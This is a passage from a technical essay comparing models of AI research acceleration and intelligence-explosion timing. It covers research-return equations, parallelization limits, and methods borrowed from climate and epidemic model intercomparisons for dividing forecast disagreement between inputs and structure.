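An explosion happens in the 49 percent of draws in which both returns are above 1. The first and last rows show the effect of changing only the equation. The efficiency return alone would give an explosion in 56 percent of draws, so also requiring enough progress in capability lowers that share by seven percentage points, a small effect for such a large conceptual change. In another 37 percent of draws, capability improves fast enough but efficiency does not.

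Tadepalli stresses that 49 percent is a share of draws, not the probability of an explosion. The draws come from ranges chosen to span the published evidence, and other reasonable ranges would give a different share. For instance, the median capability return in the simulations is 2.01 rather than 3.45, mostly because the central values of σ and the task-length figure lie well above the middle of their ranges.

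The rate of efficiency progress contributes more to the uncertainty about whether an explosion occurs than the other five inputs combined. Knowing that rate exactly would remove 45 percent of the uncertainty, while knowing all five other inputs would remove 24 percent. An explosion occurs in none of the draws in the slowest fifth for efficiency progress and in 85 percent of those in the fastest fifth.

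These percentages apply only within Tadepalli's equations. Knowing σ would remove just 2 percent of the uncertainty there, but in Whitfill and Wu's equation the answer depends largely on whether σ is above or below 1.

The model also leaves out the possibility that AI becomes better than people at choosing what to investigate. It counts such an improvement only as higher efficiency on that task. *TasteVal* (2026), which compares AI systems' choice of experiments with that of human experts, suggests that this omission matters. It estimates that AI's research taste doubles with every 4.6-point rise in the Epoch Capabilities Index, compared with about 8 points under Kokotajlo's settings in the AI Futures Model. At the index's recent pace of about 15 points a year, taste would double about every four months instead of every six. Using the new estimate in the AI Futures Model raises the share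 of simulations with a taste-only singularity from 51 to 88 percent, assuming that taste keeps improving at this rate throughout the forecast.

### A ceiling on parallel research

In the standard equation, doubling the number of researchers always speeds up progress by the same proportion, whether there are a thousand of them or a trillion. Trammell (2026), in *Even after R&D is automated, parallelization constraints could delay a technological singularity*, considers this implausible. However many engineers join a robot factory today, they can't double its productivity in the next ten minutes, because they have to design, build and test improvements in sequence.

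Trammell therefore adds a ceiling on how much research effort can be useful at once. The ceiling depends on what Trammell calls parallelization technology, the tools and methods for dividing up research and combining the results. One example is the software Anthropic has developed for coordinating teams of AI agents. Effective research effort is the smaller of the available effort and this ceiling.

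There are three cases:

1. If parallelization technology improves at least as fast as research effort grows, the standard result holds.
2. If it improves more slowly than research effort but faster than the technological frontier advances, an explosion still happens, but more slowly.
3. If it improves only fast enough to sustain exponential growth, automating research can raise the growth rate but can't make it accelerate forever.

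A simplified version shows how demanding this could be. Suppose that the number of AI researchers who can usefully work at once grows in proportion to A^p. While this ceiling limits research, progress accelerates only if

p > 1/r.

If r is 1.07, p has to be above 0.93. When software is 1,000 times as efficient, the same chips can run 1,000 times as many AI researchers as before, and the number able to work usefully would have to be more than about 640 times the original number. If r is 1.4, the central estimate for image recognition, about 140 times the original number would be enough.

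*The Singularity Has a Distribution* (2026) proves that the same threshold applies to a company that moves a growing share of its AI researchers to other work, such as safety. Moving a constant share only delays the explosion. At the paper's central value of r, about 1.39, growth stops accelerating if the share reaches 47 percent at ten times today's capability and 85 percent at 1,000 times. With Tadepalli's r of 1.07, 14 and 36 percent would be enough.

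Trammell gives two reasons to expect a ceiling. Some experiments have steps that must happen in order, so more chips allow more experiments but do not make each one finish sooner. Researchers also have to coordinate, learn from each other's results and avoid repeating the same ideas. Copies of an AI have advantages here because they can share code and records instantly and need no training period. This could raise the ceiling a lot when AI takes over from people, but a one-time rise only delays the problem if the number of AI researchers keeps growing. Copies of one AI may also think too much alike. Trammell suggests that a hundred Einsteins might have taken longer to advance quantum mechanics than one Einstein and one Bohr.

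Historical data provide little information about this ceiling because there have usually been too few researchers to reach it. An r above 1 no longer guarantees an explosion, though an r below 1 would still rule one out. Trammell proposes an experiment in which larger and larger groups of AI agents work for a fixed time on one problem, such as making a small language model cheaper to train. The results would show at what size additional agents mostly repeat each other's work, and whether better coordination tools raise that size. The time limit is important because over a longer period, progress would also slow as the easy ideas ran out.

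The ceiling applies to the number of researchers, not their quality. If AI's research taste improves as fast as *TasteVal* estimates, progress could accelerate even after adding more copies stops helping.

### Growth that accelerates without reaching infinity

In the standard equation with fixed compute, growth that keeps accelerating also reaches infinity by a finite date. In *The Dynamics of Intelligence Explosions*, Ord shows that this isn't true in general. The simplest counterexample is

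dA/dt = A log A.

The growth rate is log A, which rises without limit, so A eventually overtakes every exponential. But A is finite on every date. The time to get from A₀ to infinity is the integral of 1/(A log A), which is infinite. The result depends on small differences in the equation:

| dA/dt proportional to | Growth of A over time | Infinite by a finite date? |
|---|---|---|
| A | Exponential | No |
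| A log A | Doubly exponential | No |
| A (log A)² | Faster than doubly exponential | Yes |
| A^1.001 | Hyperbolic | Yes |

The second row could describe AI research if A is the number of AI researchers and each researcher's contribution grows with the logarithm of that number, because they learn a little from each other. Ord considers this a narrow case, since duplicated effort or ideas becoming harder to find could easily change the equation.

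Growth without a singularity (a date at which A becomes infinite) can still be faster over any range that matters in practice. Suppose that software efficiency doubles every six months at first. With r at 1.07 and λ at 0.6, the standard equation gives a singularity after 18 years, and software becomes a million times as efficient after 7.7 years. If the growth rate instead rises in proportion to log A, and A starts at 10, there is never a singularity, but the millionfold improvement takes only 3.2 years. (The values of λ and the starting A are illustrative.)

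This second path would not count as an explosion under Tadepalli's definition, which requires each 1 percent rise in A to raise the growth rate by at least some fixed percentage. With A log A, the percentage increase shrinks towards zero as A grows, even though the growth rate never stops rising.

#### The time for one round of improvement

Ord's larger objection concerns what he calls the generation time, which is how long one round of improvement takes, including any training. If the generation time stays constant, a singularity is impossible however much each round achieves, because only a finite number of rounds can happen by any given date.

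A singularity requires infinitely many rounds in a finite time, so the generation times T₁, T₂, T₃ and so on must have a finite sum, while the improvements must add up to infinity. The generation times therefore have to approach zero fast enough. If the nth round takes 1/n years, the total time is infinite, but if it takes 1/n^1.01 years, the total is finite. In the second case, even tiny gains in each round can produce a singularity.

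An example from the computer scientist Ray Solomonoff satisfies both conditions. If AI researchers take two years to double the speed of computers, the faster computers let them make the next doubling in one year and the one after that in six months. If each doubling keeps taking half as long as the last, infinitely many take four years in total. Ord doubts that real generation times could shrink like this. An AI can redesign the software tools around it in seconds, but those tools are a small part of what makes an AI capable. Improving the main training method takes months, and developing a successor to the machines that make today's most advanced chips could take decades.

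If the generation time has a minimum, Ord expects growth to accelerate as AI speeds up each round, then continue at a high but roughly steady rate, and finally level off near a limit. This could still be dangerous. If AI made progress ten times as fast, a year would bring as much progress as a decade at the human pace, even though growth followed the same curve as before.

Ord's analysis also implies that a measurement of r alone cannot show whether A becomes infinite, because that depends on how research responds at every level of A, including levels far beyond anything observed. A measured r above 1 is evidence of acceleration over the range that the data cover. Extending it further requires an assumption about the shape of the curve, such as Tadepalli's assumption that η and μ never change. Accelerating growth over a known period does not guarantee a singularity, even if the acceleration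 continues. If software improved by 10 percent in one month, 20 percent in the next and 30 percent in the next, and the pattern continued, there would never be a singularity.

### The verdicts on one set of estimates

The table shows the results of applying each rule to Tadepalli's estimates. The last column gives the share of the 200,000 draws in which the rule predicts an explosion. This share is more informative than the central estimate because 1.07 is so close to the threshold.

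| Rule | Condition | Verdict on the central estimates | Share of draws |
|---|---|---|---|
| Standard equation | r > 1 | Explosion, just | 56% |
| Whitfill and Wu, σ = 2.58 | r > 1 | Explosion, just, but none if r counts past experiments (0.80) | 56% |
| Whitfill and Wu, σ about 0 | β < 0 | No explosion | 0% |
| Whitfill, cheaper experiments, σ below 1 | High enough returns for both AI labour and experiments | None; the return for experiments is missing | At most 56% |
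| Tadepalli | Both returns above 1 | Explosion, just | 49% |
| Trammell | r > 1, and parallelization technology improves fast enough | None; the improvement rate of that technology is missing | At most 56% |
| Ord, for a singularity | Generation times with a finite sum, and unlimited improvement | None; present generation times and their minimum are missing | Unknown |

The largest change in the table comes from Whitfill and Wu's choice between compute and frontier experiments, which moves the share from 56 percent to zero. Tadepalli's second condition has little effect because, on current evidence, capability is improving much faster than the condition requires.

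Better data could narrow several of these disagreements. AI companies know how much research compute they used each year, and publishing the figures would replace Whitfill and Wu's weakest assumption. They could also measure how quickly their AI systems get cheaper to run at a fixed level of performance, which would reduce Tadepalli's largest uncertainty. Trammell's experiment could measure the current limit on parallel work and how it changes with better tools. Ord suggests that governments require the leading companies to report their generation times.

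The choice of equation depends partly on whether research needs frontier-scale experiments, and researchers could partly answer that by checking how often a result from a small model still holds for a large one. If small tests are reliable, more efficient software allows more useful experiments, and Whitfill's revised rule is the better choice. If they are unreliable, the σ of about zero becomes more plausible, although it would still need better data to support it.

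Other choices depend on what the model is for. A model of AI replacing human researchers can leave out superhuman taste, as Tadepalli's does, but a forecast of superintelligence can't. No measurement can establish that a power law fitted to today's software will hold after a millionfold improvement. Data also can't settle whether "explosion" should mean a singularity, growth that keeps accelerating, or a decade of progress in a year, so two forecasters who agree on the path of AI progress for the next ten years could still disagree about whether to call it an explosion.

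## Dividing disagreement between inputs and structure

Two models that disagree usually differ in both their inputs and their equations. If each model can run on the other's inputs, a swap test can divide the disagreement between these two causes in four runs.

Suppose that model P predicts a milestone in 4 years, model Q predicts it in 12, and their builders exchange inputs. The results (invented for this example) are:

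| | P's inputs | Q's inputs |
|---|---|---|
| P's equations | 4 years | 6 years |
| Q's equations | 7 years | 12 years |

The gap is 8 years. Changing P's inputs first moves the forecast from 4 to 6 years, and replacing the equations then moves it to 12. This assigns 2 years to inputs and 6 to structure. Replacing the equations first moves the forecast from 4 to 7 years, and changing the inputs then moves it to 12, which assigns 5 years to inputs and 3 to structure. So the same four runs can make the disagreement look mostly structural or mostly due to inputs, depending on which change comes first.

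The answers differ because the inputs and the equations interact. Switching to Q's inputs adds 2 years under P's equations but 5 under Q's. The interaction is

12 − 6 − 7 + 4 = 3 years.

This could happen if Q's inputs include slower growth in computing power and only Q's equations make research depend on experiments. The slower growth would then cause a longer delay in Q than in P.

Averaging the two orders gives 3.5 years for inputs and 4.5 for structure, which is the same as dividing the interaction equally. The equal division is only a convention, so a comparison should include all four forecasts as well as the averages.

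### More than two differences

Climate scientists face the same problem when they explain past temperatures. Lunt, Chandan and colleagues (2021), in *Multi-variate factorisation of numerical simulations*, use the example of the Pliocene, a period about 3 million years ago when the oceans were roughly 2.5 to 3.5 °C warmer than before industrialisation. To divide the warming between carbon dioxide and smaller ice sheets, they would run a climate model with all four combinations of carbon dioxide level and ice sheet size, then average each factor's effect over the two orders in which the factors can be changed.

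Adding vegetation as a third factor requires eight runs, and there are six orders in which to make the changes. Write T₁₀₀ for the temperature when only the first factor has changed, T₁₁₀ when the first two have, and so on. The average contribution of the first factor is then

[2(T₁₀₀ − T₀₀₀) + (T₁₁₀ − T₀₁₀) + (T₁₀₁ − T₀₀₁) + 2(T₁₁₁ − T₀₁₁)] / 6.

The first and last differences count double because the factor comes first in two of the six orders and last in two. With equal weights, the three contributions would generally not add up to the total change.

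For AI models, the third factor could be a coding error or a different definition of the milestone. Each additional factor doubles the number of runs, so ten factors need 1,024.

The reruns of Davidson's Full Takeoff Model with newer data include all four combinations of two input changes, faster growth in effective compute and a lower training requirement. Averaging over the two orders in which the changes can be made attributes about four years of the eleven-year shift to faster growth and seven to the lower requirement, although the forecaster had credited faster growth with about half. Because both changes are inputs, these runs don't measure the effect of structure. Checking the AI Futures Project's division of its own five-year shift would require running the old equations with the new inputs and the new equations with the old inputs.

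### Inputs that fit only one model

A swap test can mislead when an input value that suits one model is wrong for another. *Micro and macro parametric uncertainty in climate change prediction* (de Melo Viríssimo and Stainforth, 2025) describes how climate modelers adjust uncertain values until a model reproduces past observations. If the model lacks a real process, the adjusted value may compensate for the omission. Using that value in a model that includes the process would then count its effect twice.

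For example, Tadepalli's estimate of the returns to AI research (r = 1.07) counts only research staff. Using it in a model that also includes experiments would count some progress twice, once as the result of researchers' work and once as the result of computing power.

It is therefore better for teams to exchange the historical data behind r and each estimate r for their own equations. Any difference between the estimates then counts as structural. This doesn't work for inputs that come from judgment, such as the time horizon an Automated Coder (AC) needs. Teams have to exchange those inputs directly and check that they mean the same thing in both models.

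### Six climate models with the same uncertainties

A swap test explains the gap between two particular forecasts. It doesn't show how much of the overall uncertainty comes from inputs, because each input takes only two values. Gillingham, Nordhaus and colleagues addressed this broader question in *Modeling Uncertainty in Integrated Assessment of Climate Change*, using six models that combine the economy and the climate.

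They varied population growth, productivity growth and climate sensitivity, which is the eventual warming from a doubling of carbon dioxide. The study had five steps:

1. Each team ran its model on a grid of five values for each input, or 125 combinations. Population growth, for instance, was 0.5 or 1 percentage point above or below the team's own baseline, or equal to it.
2. The researchers fitted a simple formula to each model's results. It includes the three inputs, their squares and their products, so it can represent curves and interactions.
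3. They chose one probability distribution for each input. The distribution for population came from published projections, the one for productivity from a survey of 13 growth experts, and the one for climate sensitivity from an earlier study.
4. They drew a million values from each distribution and put the same draws through all six formulas.
5. They compared the spread between the models' average results with the total spread.

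The second step uses formulas because some of the models are too slow to run a million times. The formulas explained more than 99.5 percent of the variation in the models' temperatures for 2100, with typical errors of 0.05 to 0.15 °C.

Gillingham and colleagues also tested the shortcut by running one of the models, FUND, a million times. For most outputs, the formula's average was within about 0.3 percent of the model's, and its standard deviation was within about 1.2 percent. For economic damages, the average was off by 7 percent and the standard deviation by 44 percent. Extrapolation may have contributed to these errors. The researchers had set the grid before they had the distributions, and its highest growth rate reached only the 83rd percentile. In another model, DICE, the formula overestimated warming at very high growth rates because it did not allow for fossil fuels running out. Researchers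 comparing models of AI can avoid part of this problem by agreeing on the distributions first and then choosing a grid that covers them.

#### Reading 0.26 and 0.80

The study reports the standard deviation of the models' averages divided by the total standard deviation. These ratios are easy to mistake for shares. Variances add up but standard deviations do not, so the ratio has to be squared to get the share of variance:

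| Output | Ratio of standard deviations | Share of variance from model differences |
|---|---|---|
| Economic output, 2100 | 0.14 | 2% |
| Carbon dioxide concentration, 2100 | 0.24 | 6% |
| Temperature, 2100 | 0.26 | 7% |
| Emissions, 2100 | 0.38 | 14% |
| Economic damages, 2100 | 0.45 | 20% |
| Social cost of carbon, 2020 | 0.80 | 64% |

Differences between the models account for about 7 percent of the variance in temperature, and the three inputs account for about 93 percent. Gillingham and colleagues attribute about a quarter of the total uncertainty to model differences and the rest to inputs, which makes the models look more important than their share of the variance does.

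Only three of the models calculate the social cost of carbon, which is the economic harm from one more ton of carbon dioxide. Their median estimates are $18 for DICE, $15 for WITCH and $2 for FUND, mainly because warming does much less damage in FUND. With only three models, the 64 percent share is imprecise, but the gap between their estimates is clearly large enough to matter.

#### What counts as a model difference

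The teams shared only the increments and kept their own baselines. A difference between two models' averages can therefore come from different baselines as well as different equations. Gillingham and colleagues say that centring the grids on shared values would not have affected their results. That is plausible for temperature, since the baseline forecasts for 2100 were all within about half a degree of each other.

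The same approach would fail for AI models because their baselines are much further apart, so an AI comparison has to share the central values too. Otherwise, P and Q from the swap test would keep their central forecasts of 4 and 12 years, and the whole 8-year gap would count as a model difference even though inputs account for 3.5 years of it.

The similar baselines may also make structure look less important than it is. Gillingham and colleagues think the baselines are probably similar because modelers revised their models after earlier comparisons. If so, the 7 percent partly reflects the modelers' influence on each other.

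The share for economic output is low for another reason. The six models represent technology too differently to use the same productivity input, so the researchers asked each team to adjust its own technology settings until output per person grew by the required amount. This made the models respond almost identically. If AI forecasters adjusted every model to produce the same growth in effective compute, they would likewise find little disagreement about it.

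The result for the social cost of carbon depends on assumed climate damages, which the researchers did not vary because half the models don't include damages. Differences in these assumptions therefore count as structural, although some are differences in numbers within similar equations.

#### Where the split hides structure

The study's calculation uses a general rule:

total variance = variance of the models' averages + average variance within the models.

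Structure can affect the second term as well as the first. Suppose an uncertain input u has mean 0 and variance 1, and two equally likely models forecast 10 + u and 10 + 3u years. Both forecasts have mean 10, so the first term is zero. The variances within the models are 1 and 9, so the second term is their average, 5. The rule therefore assigns all the variance to inputs, even though one model is three times as sensitive to u as the other.

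Averaging the two forecasts for each value of u separates out the interaction. The average is 10 + 2u, which has a variance of 4, so inputs alone account for four fifths of the total variance, structure alone for none of it, and their interaction for the remaining fifth. The climate models also differ in how strongly they respond to an input. An extra degree of climate sensitivity raises the temperature in 2100 by about 0.4 °C in the least responsive model and by nearly 1 °C in the most responsive one, so the 93 percent includes some structural disagreement.

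The split also depends on how uncertain the inputs are. If all three input distributions had been half as wide, model differences would have accounted for roughly a quarter of the temperature variance instead of 7 percent, with no change in any model. Using ranges that are too narrow for AI inputs will make structure look more important than it is.

### Changes needed for AI models

The climate method works well when outputs change smoothly with the inputs. AI forecasts often don't, because some runs never reach the milestone and others speed up sharply once r is above 1.

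#### Runs that never arrive

If a run never reaches AC, its arrival date is infinite, and so is the average date over all runs. The probability of arrival by a stated year is always finite, and every model can output it.

Suppose two equally weighted models use the same input distributions and give AC a 20 and a 60 percent chance of arriving by 2030. The average is 40 percent. If each run scores 1 when AC arrives by then and 0 otherwise, the total variance is 0.4 × 0.6 = 0.24. The variance between the two models is 0.04, so model differences account for 17 percent of the total.

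The organisers should repeat this for several forecast years, since both models may give a probability near zero for 2027 and near one for 2060. They can also report the average wait with a cutoff, treating every run with no arrival by 2050 as if the arrival happened in 2050.

A quadratic formula fits dates badly if some of them are infinite. One solution is to fit two formulas, one for whether the milestone arrives before the simulation ends and one for the date in runs where it does. The organisers should then test both on runs they did not use for fitting. Fast models may not need a formula. Tadepalli, for instance, could evaluate 200,000 draws directly. A formula is more useful for *GATE*, which has to search for the best investment path in every run.

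#### Sudden changes near r = 1

In the standard research equation with fixed compute, software efficiency reaches infinity after a time of 1/((λ − β)g), where g is the initial growth rate. *The Singularity Has a Distribution* works through a case in which λ − β is 0.39 and the first doubling would take 4.5 months at the initial growth rate, so efficiency reaches infinity after 16.65 months. The table keeps that initial rate and varies λ − β, and its last column comes from the same equation.

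| λ − β | Time to infinite efficiency | Time to a thousandfold improvement |
|---|---|---|
| 0.39 | 17 months | 16 months |
| 0.10 | 5.4 years | 32 months |
| 0.01 | 54 years | 43 months |
| 0 | Never | 45 months |
| −0.10 | Never | 65 months |

Lowering λ − β from 0.01 to 0 changes the second column from 54 years to never, but adds less than two months to the time for a thousandfold improvement. A simple formula can fit the last column across the threshold, which no smooth formula can do for the second column. The time for a thousandfold improvement is also closer to what most readers want to know.

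The organisers would still have to define the improvement. *What if automating AI R&D triggers an intelligence explosion?* (2026) points out that researchers do not know how a single measure of software quality should weigh cheaper operation against new abilities. A thousandfold improvement may mean 1,000 times as many copies of today's AI in one model and a much more capable AI in another. Unless the models share a definition, their results will differ partly because they measure improvement differently.

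Some models also involve chance. *The Singularity Has a Distribution* models progress as separate discoveries instead of a smooth flow. When discoveries are large, the inputs of its 17-month example give the explosion a 14 to 20 percent chance of coming within a year. The timing would remain uncertain even if everyone knew the right inputs and equations. The organisers should run such a model many times with each set of inputs and report the effect of chance separately.

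#### Interactions and correlated inputs

The usual way to rank uncertain inputs is to ask how much of the variance would disappear, on average, if someone learned one input exactly. This share is the input's first-order Sobol index:

S = 1 − (average variance that remains after learning the input) / (total variance).

Tadepalli's figures of 45 percent for efficiency progress and 24 percent for the other five inputs together are shares of this kind. The remaining 31 percent comes from interactions between efficiency progress and the other five inputs. For example, knowing only that research staff grew unusually slowly tells us little about the result, because the result also depends on how fast efficiency improved.

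These shares can be added without double counting because the draws for the six inputs were independent. With correlated inputs, learning one also provides information about the others. For example, if a forecast is the sum of two equally uncertain inputs with a correlation of 0.6, learning either one removes 80 percent of the forecast's variance, so their separate shares add up to 160 percent.

*Shapley effects for sensitivity analysis with correlated inputs* (Iooss, 2017) examines a solution from game theory that works like the swap test, averaging each input's contribution over all the orders in which someone could learn the inputs. In this example, either input removes 80 percent if learned first and 20 percent if learned second, so each gets 50 percent. *Shapley effect estimation in reliability-oriented sensitivity analysis with correlated inputs* (2022) adapts the method to yes-or-no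 outcomes, such as whether a system fails. It would also suit questions such as whether AC arrives by 2030.

Correlations between inputs mattered little in the climate study. Even a perfect correlation between population growth and productivity growth changed the standard deviation of temperature in DICE by only 9 percent. AI forecasters can't assume the same, because in the AI Futures Model the correlation between progress in coding and progress in research taste makes very fast and very slow takeoffs more common than independent draws would.

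#### Inputs that some models lack

Inputs that every model has, such as growth in software efficiency, are easy to vary in a comparison. The training requirement is harder to handle because the Full Takeoff Model uses it and Tadepalli's model does not. Holding it fixed would make the Full Takeoff Model's results look too certain. Varying it would widen the spread of those results relative to Tadepalli's, partly because the Full Takeoff Model would then account for more unknowns.

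The organisers can do two sets of runs, one varying only the shared inputs and the other also varying each model's own additional inputs, and publish the difference. If the spread of the Full Takeoff Model's dates doubles in the second set, much of its uncertainty comes from inputs that the other models leave out.

### Turning mechanisms on and off

Comparing complete models shows that structure matters but not which part of it. Two models may differ in a dozen equations, and some of the differences may cancel. A clearer test is to build the disputed mechanisms into one model and give each of them a switch:

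| Mechanism | Off | On |
|---|---|---|
| Experiment compute | Labour alone drives research | Research needs labour and experiments |
| Training time | Better algorithms improve AI at once | They improve AI after the next training run |
| Research taste | AI speeds up coding only | AI also gets better at choosing experiments |
| Full automation | AI's share of tasks approaches 100 percent | AI's share reaches 100 percent |
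| Time horizons | Every doubling is equally hard | Each doubling is easier than the last |

Five on/off switches, one for each mechanism, give 32 versions of a model, which can all share the same inputs and all other code. Averaging each switch's effect over every order in which the switches can be changed gives each mechanism's share of a gap in results. However, the number of versions doubles with each added switch, and *Sequential Factor Separation for the Analysis of Numerical Model Simulations* (2017) warns that experiments with many such factors are far from straightforward to analyse.

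Each version also has to fit the same historical data. Turning on experiment compute without re-estimating r would stop the model from matching past software progress, and its forecast would mix the effects of the mechanism and the bad fit.

METR's simplified version of the AI Futures Model shows why it would help to change structural assumptions one at a time. It has eight inputs instead of 33, and METR lists seven structural differences between the two models. One of them, a more generous assumption about how well compute can replace labour, makes timelines shorter, and METR says the others do not. METR concluded that the original model's results were fairly robust to simplification, but because all seven differences were introduced at once, along with the changes to the inputs, large effects that cancelled each other out would have looked the same.

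#### A climate model with six versions

In *Climate nonlinearities*, Cael (2022) used a switch to measure structural uncertainty in a one-equation climate model of the kind found in some economic models. The switch selects one of six versions of the equation. In the simplest, warming always responds to extra heat in the same way. In others, the response changes as the planet warms, or part of it takes decades to appear.

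All six versions began with equal weight. Cael ran each with many different input values, compared the results with observed temperatures from 1850 to 2020, and gave more weight to the runs that fitted better. The best version received 45 percent of the weight. For one emissions scenario, the range containing the middle half of the forecasts for 2100 was three times as wide with all six versions as with the best version alone.

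In Cael's study, structure mattered more than inputs. Gillingham and colleagues found the opposite for temperature in their six-model study. The main reason for the difference is probably that Cael used fixed emissions scenarios, which remove uncertainty about economic growth. That uncertainty had the largest effect on temperature in the six-model study. Both results can be right because the two studies divide up different uncertainties.

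Weighting versions by how well they fit the past can favour a version that fits for the wrong reason. In Cael's best version, warming gets harder as the planet heats up, while complex climate models usually show the opposite. Cael suspects that this result reflects a recent geographical pattern of warming rather than a lasting effect of temperature. AI forecasters have far less data to catch such mistakes. METR thinks it probably can't test its model on the years before 2026, because AI did very little to automate research before 2025. For now, the weights on different AI models have to come from judgment, so the organisers should show how the split changes with other weights.

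### Whether the climate result applies to AI

There is good evidence that inputs strongly affect AI forecasts. Sarma and colleagues call the biological anchors model extremely sensitive because modest changes in its biological estimates can move its forecasts by decades. Changing one input to the AI Futures Model can likewise move its forecast date for AC by about two decades.

METR also tried several variations on the AI Futures Model and came to think that any reasonable timelines model would predict superhuman AI researchers before 2036, unless progress stalls or people deliberately slow it. In METR's simplified model, the predicted date falls past 2036 only if returns to software research diminish steeply and automation increases slowly as AI improves. The test was informal and the models were closely related, so it is only modest evidence that equations matter less than inputs.

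Kokotajlo took the opposite view about takeoff in the AI Futures Project's December 2025 update, writing that disputes about how to model it mattered more at that stage than evidence about the values of the inputs. Unlike the AI models, the climate models had also gone through years of comparison and revision before the six-model study. The AI models differ on basic assumptions, such as whether research needs experiments and whether automation can ever be complete.

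The research equations from the previous section allow a small version of the climate calculation, because three of them give a yes-or-no answer on the same 200,000 draws from Tadepalli. The share of draws with an explosion was 56 percent for the standard equation, 49 percent for Tadepalli's and zero for Whitfill and Wu's with σ at about zero. With equal weight on each equation, the variance divides like this:

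| Source | Share of variance |
|---|---|
| Inputs alone | 45% |
| Structure alone | 27% |
| Interaction | 27% |

Structure accounts for a larger share of the disagreement here than in the climate study's temperature forecasts, and the interaction between inputs and structure accounts for as much as structure does. The interaction arises because the equations all predict no explosion when efficiency progress is slow but give different results when it is fast.

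The result depends heavily on which equations are compared. Without Whitfill and Wu's, structure alone accounts for less than 1 percent of the disagreement, but with only theirs and the standard equation, it accounts for 39 percent. The choice of statistical method therefore matters less than how plausible it is that AI research can't progress without more frontier-scale experiments.

Model structure probably matters less for dates in the next few years than for takeoff and long-run growth, because equations that agree near present conditions can diverge as conditions move further from today's. For example, the median elasticity of substitution (σ) between labour and compute is about 0.87 in the AI Futures Model, while METR's model sets it at 1. METR argues that this choice has little effect on timelines, because the ratio of labour to compute changes only 10- to 100-fold over the period.

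Suppose the two inputs start with equal weight and only labour grows. If labour increases 100-fold, research effort rises tenfold with σ at 1 and about sevenfold with σ at 0.87. If labour increases a millionfold, as it might after full automation, research effort rises 1,000-fold with σ at 1 but only 46-fold with σ at 0.87. Forecasters could therefore use either value to date AC, but the choice matters when they predict what happens after it.

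## Organising a repeated comparison

The split between inputs and structure changes whenever someone revises a model or publishes new data, which for AI happens every few months, so a single comparison would soon be out of date. Organisers need a small set of runs that they can repeat on a schedule, under rules that keep the rounds comparable.

Nobody runs such an exercise for AI yet. In their RAND review, Sarma and colleagues point out that single teams or individuals typically built the influential models, and that independent researchers have not systematically tried to reproduce the results or look for coding errors. (A blogger exposed the bug that made the forecasts of the AI Futures Project's old model nine months too early.) They recommend permanent independent testing, like that given to climate models, intelligence forecasts and macroeconomic projections. Outside teams would challenge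 each model's main assumptions, publish how its results change with different inputs, and check its predictions as evidence comes in. They also want a public record of the assumptions in each leading model, which would be a good starting point for choosing shared inputs.

### What other fields fix in advance

The Energy Modeling Forum, based at Stanford University, has compared energy models since 1976. Each study starts from a policy question. A working group of modelers and people who use their results agrees on a few scenarios that every modeling team then runs. This keeps the study focused on outputs that somebody needs.

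The Coupled Model Intercomparison Project, which compares climate models, requires each participating team to run a few standard experiments, such as one in which carbon dioxide suddenly quadruples. Other experiments are optional. Because the required experiments stay almost the same from one phase to the next, scientists can see how a model has changed as well as how it differs from others.

Epidemic modellers separated forecasts from scenario projections. During the COVID-19 pandemic, American teams sent short-term forecasts to a shared hub every week in a common file format, and the organisers scored them against the numbers later reported. Another hub collected projections for several months ahead under four scenarios, which typically combined two levels of two uncertain factors, such as vaccination and the spread of a new variant. Those projections are harder to score, because a team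 can be wrong about deaths just by being given a scenario that didn't happen.

Guan, Qin and colleagues (2026), in *Multi-Model Ensembles in Ecosystem Modeling*, distinguish comparing models to find where they disagree with each other and with observations (an intercomparison) from averaging their predictions (an ensemble). They argue that the intercomparison should come first and should determine which models enter the average and with what weight. They also warn that a badly designed ensemble can create false confidence.

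### Five runs

A compulsory core for AI models could consist of five runs:

| Run | What the organisers fix | What it measures |
|---|---|---|
| Own inputs | Milestone definitions, and the assumption that nobody slows AI development | What each model forecasts as it stands |
| Shared central inputs | One value or time series for each shared input | How far apart the equations are when the numbers match |
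| Shared distributions | One joint probability distribution for the shared inputs | How much of the uncertainty comes from inputs |
| One mechanism | Everything except one disputed mechanism, which each team switches on and off | What that mechanism does in each model |
| One policy | Everything except one change in policy | Whether models that agree on dates also agree on what would move them |

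The run in which each model uses its own inputs is the only forecast, so it is the one to score against events. The other runs are experiments and, like the epidemic scenarios, may describe conditions that never occur.

The organisers supply the shared central inputs, which are historical series for compute, spending, research staff and software progress, plus one projection of anything the models don't calculate themselves. Each team then estimates its own model's returns to research from the same history. The remaining gap between two models may depend on the input values chosen, since inputs and equations interact. Repeating the run with a slow and a fast set of inputs would show whether it does. If two models are one year apart on the slow set and six years apart on the fast set, no single number describes the structural gap between them.

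The shared-distributions run follows the method that Gillingham and colleagues used for climate models, but adds shared central values and correlations between inputs. Every team uses the same input draws and reports the probability that each milestone arrives by the end of each year.

In the mechanism run, the obvious assumption to change first is whether research needs experiment compute, because it made the largest difference when several research equations used the same estimates. A team that can't change this assumption in its model should enter "not possible" instead of leaving a gap. Each version of a model has to fit the same past data before it makes a prediction.

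### A six-week delay as the policy run

*We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (Amodei, 2026) announced that Anthropic had delayed pretraining its next model by at least six weeks. Pretraining is the long first stage of training, in which a model learns from a very large body of data. The next day, *Reacting to Dario’s “We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2”* (Lifland, 2026) reported that the AI Futures Project's modeling implied the delay would postpone dangerous capabilities by a median of only two to three days, which Lifland considers a slight underestimate.

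That is about 5 to 7 percent of the six weeks, probably because research continues during the delay. When the training run starts, it uses better algorithms than it would have six weeks earlier, so the company recovers most of the lost time.

Lifland also gives results for waiting periods, during which a company may not use a new model for AI research:

| Policy | Median delay in the model |
|---|---|
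| One pretraining run starts six weeks late | 2–3 days for dangerous capabilities |
| 14-day waiting period throughout takeoff | About 2 weeks for the Superhuman AI Researcher (SAR), about 4 weeks for Top-Expert-Dominating AI (TED-AI) |
| 60- to 90-day waiting period from January 2027 | About 2 months for SAR, 3.5–5 months for TED-AI |

A two-week waiting period therefore delays TED-AI about ten times as long as the six-week postponement delays dangerous capabilities. The waiting period applies to each new model, so its effects add up, while the postponement affects one training run. The longest delays in the table also generously assume that the rule covers every incremental improvement to a model.

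#### The same delay in other equations

Other models could give quite different answers. Gan (2026), in *Agreements Have a Clock*, describes a takeoff that lasts 18 months at full speed, from the Automated Coder (AC) to TED-AI. Compute doubles every six months, and quadrupling research compute makes progress twice as fast. Research capacity therefore doubles every year. If K is the length of the takeoff without a pause, and a lab stops all capability research for p months starting at month s, the new length T satisfies

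2^(T/12) = 2^(K/12) + 2^(s/12) × (2^(p/12) − 1).

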